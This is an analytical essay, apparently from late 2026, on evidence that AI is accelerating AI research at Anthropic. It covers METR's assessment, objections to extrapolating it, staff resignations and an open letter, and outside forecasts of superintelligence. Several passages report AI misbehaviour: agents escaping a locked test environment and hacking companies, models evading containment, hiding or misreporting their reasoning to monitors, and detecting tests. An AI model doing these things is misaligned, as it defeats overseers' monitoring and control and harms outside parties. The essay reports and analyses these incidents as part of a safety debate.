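Anthropic chose which of its own figures to put in the paper. But according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic also invited METR to review its data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

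Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed employee surveys, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks exclude much of what people find hard about research and office work.

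The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own progress.

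Anthropic's staff had better evidence than the public for at least this estimate, which rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were included. Outsiders could not have reached the higher figure by themselves. Zinner (2026) points out in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still defend that view, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

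METR is less sure why progress sped up. It is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

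### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it means the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

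The heaviest redactions cover the details forecasters most need: the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and the analysis of several bottlenecks that might slow it down. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but outside readers can't judge how thoroughly it looked or what it might have missed.

METR doesn't appear to have published any dates from the employees it interviewed, but it describes informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup rose from about four times in the March poll of 130 people to 12 times by October 2026. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. One researcher felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model.

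METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. So if Anthropic's forecasters agree with one another, the internal data alone is unlikely to be the reason.

Still, the investigation seems to have changed some outsiders' minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised. He argued that people inside the companies had long said that what they knew pointed to short timelines, and that others should have believed them.

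This is the best support for the explanation that insiders know more. It would be stronger if METR had also published what its staff expected before they went in, because people tend to misremember their earlier views.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

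Anthropic was already close to a doubling in August, when it put the speed-up at less than double in its public risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

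The public statement was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed a large margin. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

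In its share-offering filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it. Her reading is reasonable if METR's estimates are right, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. But if the lower estimate of 1.4 is right, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold.

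### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that for the pace of progress to double, researchers' contribution must more than double. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its developers use that power, and researchers improve only the efficiency. If both used to contribute equally to progress, and growth in training compute hasn't changed, efficiency must improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

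Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

efficiency progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute follows its earlier trend, AI must make labour four to nine times as effective for efficiency to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times to account for diminishing returns, since researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Her estimate is close to the 12 times uplift that staff reported on Slack. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

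Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, with each better AI speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. The size of each step is uncertain.

Anthropic estimated in April that overall progress would double only if AI raised staff productivity about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold uplift would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. That is within METR's range, but it would mean either that something besides staff productivity was also speeding up progress or that the pace hadn't doubled.

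### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind about what they implied. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) responds partly to the AI Futures Project, which had used METR's results to bring its forecasts forward.

One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. Tadepalli thinks this growth is very likely. If AI lets a researcher test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one, the company has a strong reason to give that researcher more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before.

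A follow-up, Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model to divide the credit:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour K times as effective and Anthropic responds by multiplying its experimental compute by K. Software progress then also becomes K times as fast, with 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for about 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%.

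AI arguably deserves credit for both parts, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for Cotra's extrapolation, because software can improve quickly once AI is writing it, while more chips require factories, electricity and money. If every round of acceleration needs more experimental compute, the supply of chips limits how fast the loop can run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier companies publish how they allocate their computing power, and detailed figures could help settle how much compute contributed.

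Tadepalli also doubts the Slack polls. Under Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up for each researcher would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up frontier AI. He suspects that few of its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

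The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable model. OpenAI's question measured only what newer models add, whereas the Anthropic figure is meant to capture the whole benefit of AI. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is large, and the question's wording probably explains part of it. Tadepalli suggests that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

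His other main objection is that METR measured progress in AI research, which isn't evidence that superintelligence will follow. Many people who expect superintelligence late already accept that AI may automate AI research soon. They think getting from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats top experts at nearly everything depends on things a lab can't produce just by working faster, such as data from other fields. METR's results give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

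Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought takes a position between Cotra's and Tadepalli's. He treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Davidson acknowledges that faster growth in experimental compute would weaken the inference.

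### The forecasts this evidence bears on

Clark's forecast gains the most support, because it concerns automated AI research. METR's results make his 60% estimate for the end of 2028 easier to defend, and they fit his October view that 2027 had become more likely. They can't confirm either, because the event he forecasts requires AI to do all the research. The published measurements mainly cover well-specified tasks, which Clark already thought in May that AI was good at. He was less sure about creativity, and in the company's own test, researchers' good choices still beat the models' suggestions about 80% of the time.

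The evidence also supports Kaplan's view that people may have to decide about self-improving AI between 2027 and 2030, perhaps early in that period. If METR is right that no significant bottleneck will appear within a year, companies could face that decision in 2027. The evidence doesn't help predict what they would decide.

It has much less bearing on when AI could do most office work, which Mann, Douglas and Bricken forecast, as Kaplan also did in the same interview. The nearest evidence is the study by Wilmers and colleagues, which found that Anthropic was closing more sales per representative, processing more contracts and hiring for a smaller share of junior technical posts. But Anthropic has built its work around AI to an unusual degree, so its experience may not carry over to a hospital or an insurance company.

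The timing of these forecasts also limits how much inside evidence can explain them. METR measures the acceleration from October 2025, after Douglas gave his forecast in May and Mann gave his in July. They may have relied on other things they had seen at work, but they can't have been reacting to a speed-up that hadn't yet appeared in the data. Kaplan's interview came less than two months after the acceleration began. Only Clark's October 2026 revision could reflect a full year of it, and he explained that change by citing published results in mathematics and a public benchmark.

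## Resignations, open letters and press accounts of staff opinion

Anthropic's founders have a commercial reason to predict that superintelligence will arrive early, since investors may pay more for a company that seems close to it. People who resign in protest or complain to journalists have much less reason to repeat the company's view. Several spoke out in 2026, and the best known of them criticised how Anthropic was building advanced AI but did not accuse it of exaggerating how soon such AI could arrive.

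### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

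Coxon was vague about timing. "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," he wrote, as quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He came closest to giving a date when he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AI could hardly do that without becoming far more powerful in the next three or four years, so the claim fits the range of 2027 to 2030 that most of Anthropic's forecasters give. But "could" doesn't indicate how likely the developers think this is.

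Coxon told Axios that he quit because AI systems were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests a less reliable guide to how they behave otherwise. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he thought any company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought people's fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

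Landymore had suggested that warnings of doom are a kind of advertising for AI companies. That is harder to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could know about the company, and he may have brought much of his view of the future from OpenAI.

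One resignation is also poor evidence of what thousands of employees think, and few people have left Anthropic in this way. Nolan notes that most of the earlier public criticism from departing researchers targeted OpenAI. An exception was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and resigned in February 2026. According to Business Today (2026), he warned in his letter that humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its technical capacity. Someone could give that warning about how people will use the technology whether they expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2048.

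People who leave AI companies can also be sincere but wrong about dates. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, which still hadn't happened three years later.

### How colleagues and the company replied

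Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what AI leaders believe. The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

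Hubinger's ten-year period ends in September 2036, several years after Coxon's deadline of "the end of the decade". He confirmed that the risk was serious but did not confirm that deadline. Readers can easily miss the difference when a news story prints the two statements together.

We also can't tell from his figure when he expects superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. His estimate therefore combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. If his estimate were 12%, for example, he could think superintelligence very likely by 2036 (an 80% chance, with a 15% chance of extinction if it arrives) or unlikely (a 24% chance, with a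 50% chance of extinction if it arrives).

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was closer to Coxon on timing. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this "could happen in the next few years". He thought companies kept developing it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they feared less responsible rivals would build it first. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one manager's impression, and he gave no figures to support it.

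An Anthropic spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had dropped that policy's central promise seven months earlier, so citing it was unlikely to reassure someone who feared that competition would erode safety rules.

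The spokesperson also said that the industry should find a "lawful, verifiable way" to jointly pace the release of powerful models. Coxon and the company therefore both saw competition as a problem, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic was acting responsibly by continuing to compete until such an arrangement existed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before the resignation, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if they later needed to, though The Decoder noted that the letter did not call for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows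 for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter was published that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies. That disclosure probably encouraged some people to sign.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list of signers from the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers (47%), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number of signers later passed 1,300.

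In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz printed Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The figures are rough because Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn and counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have double-counted people who also left a comment. Still, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, a difference too large for such errors to explain.

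Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and Mann all signed the letter, and Anthropic endorsed it, citing its own research on recursive self-improvement. Employees who signed were siding with the chief executive, so the high share of Anthropic staff who signed could reflect a friendlier reception there as well as stronger beliefs. The 90% who didn't sign that day may have disagreed, or may have been busy, wary of petitions or unaware of the letter.

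The letter's only statement about timing is that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Mowshowitz took the signatures as proof that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon. He is probably right about many of them, but the sentence describes what the companies believe, and a signer could agree that they believe it without believing it too. Mowshowitz also praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected that the letter played down the danger, though he was heartened that so many people had agreed to the sentence about automating AI research.

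Some signers' comments are more informative, and the clearest statements about timing came from people at other companies. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years (2029 to 2036). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. People with quite different expectations could evidently support the same request.

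Anthropic's signers mostly wrote about how their work was changing and what they wanted done about it. Alex Cloud, a researcher, had written his own code a year earlier, but by July he gave Claude high-level instructions and Claude ran the experiments. He expected the trend to continue, "possibly to a point" where AI development involves almost no human input, but he didn't guess when.

They wanted different things, which went well beyond the letter. Luke Bennett, a manager, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately. Grace Atwood thought slowing down should mean moving more effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

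### The Axios report on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

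Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed that this last option would solve the problem. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson told Mills. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic said it had already delayed the pretraining of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

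Mills relied on "more than two dozen sources" and named none of them. Some were outside the companies, and she didn't say how many worked at Anthropic. Even 25 Anthropic employees would be less than half a percent of the 5,567 in Trask's estimate. The sources could describe their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, but readers can't tell whether "many employees" means 50 people or 2,000, or whether the most worried people were the most willing to talk. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the debate was happening, and neither company denied that in its reply.

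Some of the employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks had written in September that more senior staff were more concerned. Both accounts could be right if Marks meant senior researchers, or if executives are worried but go ahead anyway.

Mills wrote that internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so her sources were not describing superintelligence in the strict sense. She also wrote that recent breakthroughs had "shocked" researchers at both companies. If that is accurate, AI was improving faster than many insiders had expected, and their earlier forecasts were more likely to have been too late than too early.

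### Disputes about policy and disputes about dates

In all these cases, people were arguing over whether to build, release or slow down advanced AI. People with identical forecasts can disagree fiercely about that. Two researchers could both accept Clark's 60% chance that AI will train its own successor by the end of 2028. One might stay at Anthropic because she wants a careful company to get there first, while the other might resign because he thinks careful companies speed up the race. He would belong on a list of staff and former staff who disagree with Anthropic, but his forecast would not widen the range of dates.

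Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon also make the policy dispute more urgent. Coxon asked other researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", an appeal that would have little force if superintelligence were 30 years away. Like companies that want investment, people who want governments to act therefore have a reason to emphasise how close it is. They are not neutral, but their agreement with Anthropic on timing is still better evidence than another statement from the company would be.

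Some of the letter's Anthropic signers expressed doubts that bear on timing. Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he didn't believe the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, though he thought faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, reported that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team's progress, but added, "I'm not sure if or where it tops out". Neither said the company's dates were too early. Joseph's uncertainty about how far the acceleration would go matters more for forecasts of superintelligence than for those of automated research.

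Karpathy is a clearer example of someone with a later date, though he gave it before he joined Anthropic.

Protests, petitions and leaks are a poor way to find staff who think superintelligence is far off. A researcher who expects it in 2045 has little reason to resign over it in 2026 and nothing alarming to tell a journalist. He would probably leave for an ordinary reason, such as a better job, and might never mention his forecast in public.

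## How the dates compare with forecasts made outside Anthropic

Anthropic's forecasters could be right about their dates, or they could share a bias that people elsewhere don't have. Comparing their forecasts with those of people who never worked at the company can help show which, as long as both groups are forecasting the same event. By late 2026, some prominent outsiders expected automated AI research at least as soon as Clark did, while larger groups of experts gave dates for AGI that were years or decades later.

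### Automated AI research

The closest match to Clark's forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI.

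Clark's event is slightly different. It requires that no people be involved, whereas this definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could have such a system and still employ researchers because the two do better together. Clark's standard is lower in another respect, because an AI would meet it even if it trained its own successor more slowly than human experts could.

The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 48%.

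Three months earlier the two forecasts had been close. In August the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Clark had given the event he was forecasting about a 60% chance by the same date. After the November update, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Clark had given that year 30% in May. He also moved towards 2027 in October but gave no number, so it is no longer clear which of them expects it sooner.

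The group had already revised its dates twice that year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. This milestone is a lower bar, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

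METR's report on Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues in November more than any other evidence did. METR reported that the pace had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI (two to the power of 0.8). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up also put the real world about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

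They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. If the recent trend in AI's research taste continues in a straight line, the date is July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the others.

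The results are less independent than they look because most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic or METR's analysis of them. A mistake in those figures would affect several of the dates in the same way. The authors also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

### Superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is close to superintelligence in the strict sense. Mann had given a 50% chance by about 2028, but only for AI that could pass his hiring test. These outsiders therefore forecast a harder achievement for about the same time or earlier.

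Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI that autumn, from 2031 to about 2028. According to the article's headline, superintelligence could come "as soon as next year", which is earlier than Sentinel's date.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these dates are probably too early. In late November, Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

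They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving rapidly through better software alone. In that scenario, a company's supply of chips is fixed and its supply of real-world data roughly so, but better AI systems use both more efficiently to build still better systems, and this continues through many orders of magnitude before it slows. A decade's progress might take six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Tadepalli's objection that faster research may need more experimental compute is another reason to doubt it.

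Kokotajlo replied that weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people would disappear fairly quickly once AI had automated AI research. That answer depends on the acceleration happening first, which Erdil doubts. But even Erdil expects major progress in the next year. He predicts that by some time in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. He evidently has other reasons for his later date for full automation than expecting progress to stop soon.

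The 2028 and 2040 dates also differ partly because the forecasts are about different events. Both dates would be right if AI could pass Mann's hiring test in half of all jobs by value in 2028 and the rest took until 2040.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date of their own for superintelligence. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Their argument is compatible with Clark's 60% forecast, but not with the assumption that an AI able to train its successor would soon transform hospitals and courts. Their view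 of adoption is close to McCrory's, so Anthropic's own staff disagree with one another on this question.

### Larger groups of experts

These forecasters have chosen to spend their time on the subject. Broader surveys, which include people with less interest in fast progress, give later dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the largest current forecasting efforts, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's forecasts in November 2025 mostly fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies had warned of, and the experts disagreed a good deal with one another.

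In June 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, 22 years later than Mann's date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because the institute asked about agreement among experts rather than when a particular capability would exist. It asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year if that happened. Experts could take years to agree about a system that had already met Mann's test, especially since many of them dislike the term "AGI".

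The panel had become more impressed by AI in general. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the first and eighth waves of the survey. The most common choice among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, also shifted from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" by the eighth.

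Metaculus falls between the panel and Anthropic's forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, so it might exclude an AI that could run a whole research laboratory through a computer. 80,000 Hours considers that requirement too strict, but it also considers the definition too loose because it doesn't require AI to manage long projects or have new scientific ideas.

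Wording can change the answer far more than that. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task at 50% by 2047, but the chance that all occupations would be fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The estimates are too old to serve as a current forecast, but they show how risky it is to compare dates whose definitions differ.

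*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey on policy favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Like the views of Anthropic's dissenters, this is evidence of what people want done, not of when they expect superintelligence.

The table includes only the events that have a reasonably close match on both sides.

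| Event | Anthropic staff | People outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Clark: 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 (May 2026) | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) |
| Superintelligence | Mann: even odds by about 2028, loosely defined (July 2025) | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028; Sentinel: about 2028; Erdil: around 20% before 2029 (all November 2026) |
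| AGI | Karpathy: about a decade away (October 2025, before he joined) | Metaculus: even odds by 2033 (February 2026); expert panel: median of 2050 (June 2026) |

### Goals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark later cited the intern goal. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might fail completely.

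The second target falls within the period Clark considers most likely, but it is a goal rather than a forecast. A company may choose a date it has only a one-in-four chance of meeting, to hurry its staff or impress investors. The target is still informative because OpenAI will spend money trying to meet it, which makes an early date somewhat more likely.

The available date for Google DeepMind is a forecast by its chief executive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about April 2030. Anthropic's staff are therefore not unusual among the leading AI companies, if we judge those companies by their chief executives. Employees can disagree with their boss, though, as Erdil did.

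### Whose forecasts have held up

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, compared earlier forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

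Some of the misses were large. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% that September. On METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time, most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

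This is a good reason not to treat the panel's 2050 estimate as a sober correction to the industry's excitement. But most of the same forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's comparison also covers only about 18 months, in which AI progressed unusually fast, so anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have done well, with or without good reasons.

Todd's rule of thumb is that company leaders' predictions take between one and three times as long as stated, which gives a rough way to discount Anthropic's dates. Clark's May figures imply a median about 28 months after he gave them. Applying the rule gives a range from August 2028 to May 2033. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a forecaster no more biased than company leaders have recently been could still miss by almost five years.

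### Why the gap narrowed

Anthropic's staff might give earlier dates than outsiders because they have seen private evidence, because people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to work there, or because the two groups mean different things by the same terms. Changes in outside forecasts during 2026 help a little to distinguish between these explanations.

Private evidence clearly had some effect on forecasts. Lifland and colleagues had barely changed their dates in August, then moved them sharply within a week of METR's report, although their definitions hadn't changed and nobody had hired them. Differences in information could therefore explain more of the gap between insiders and outsiders than sceptics of Anthropic assumed.

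But those forecasters were easier to persuade than the average expert. They already considered it quite possible that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, as it does in the scenario they published. That was their most likely year, though their medians were later. Mann took his date from their scenario, and they have now used Anthropic's data to revise their own. Their agreement with the company's staff is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never read each other's work.

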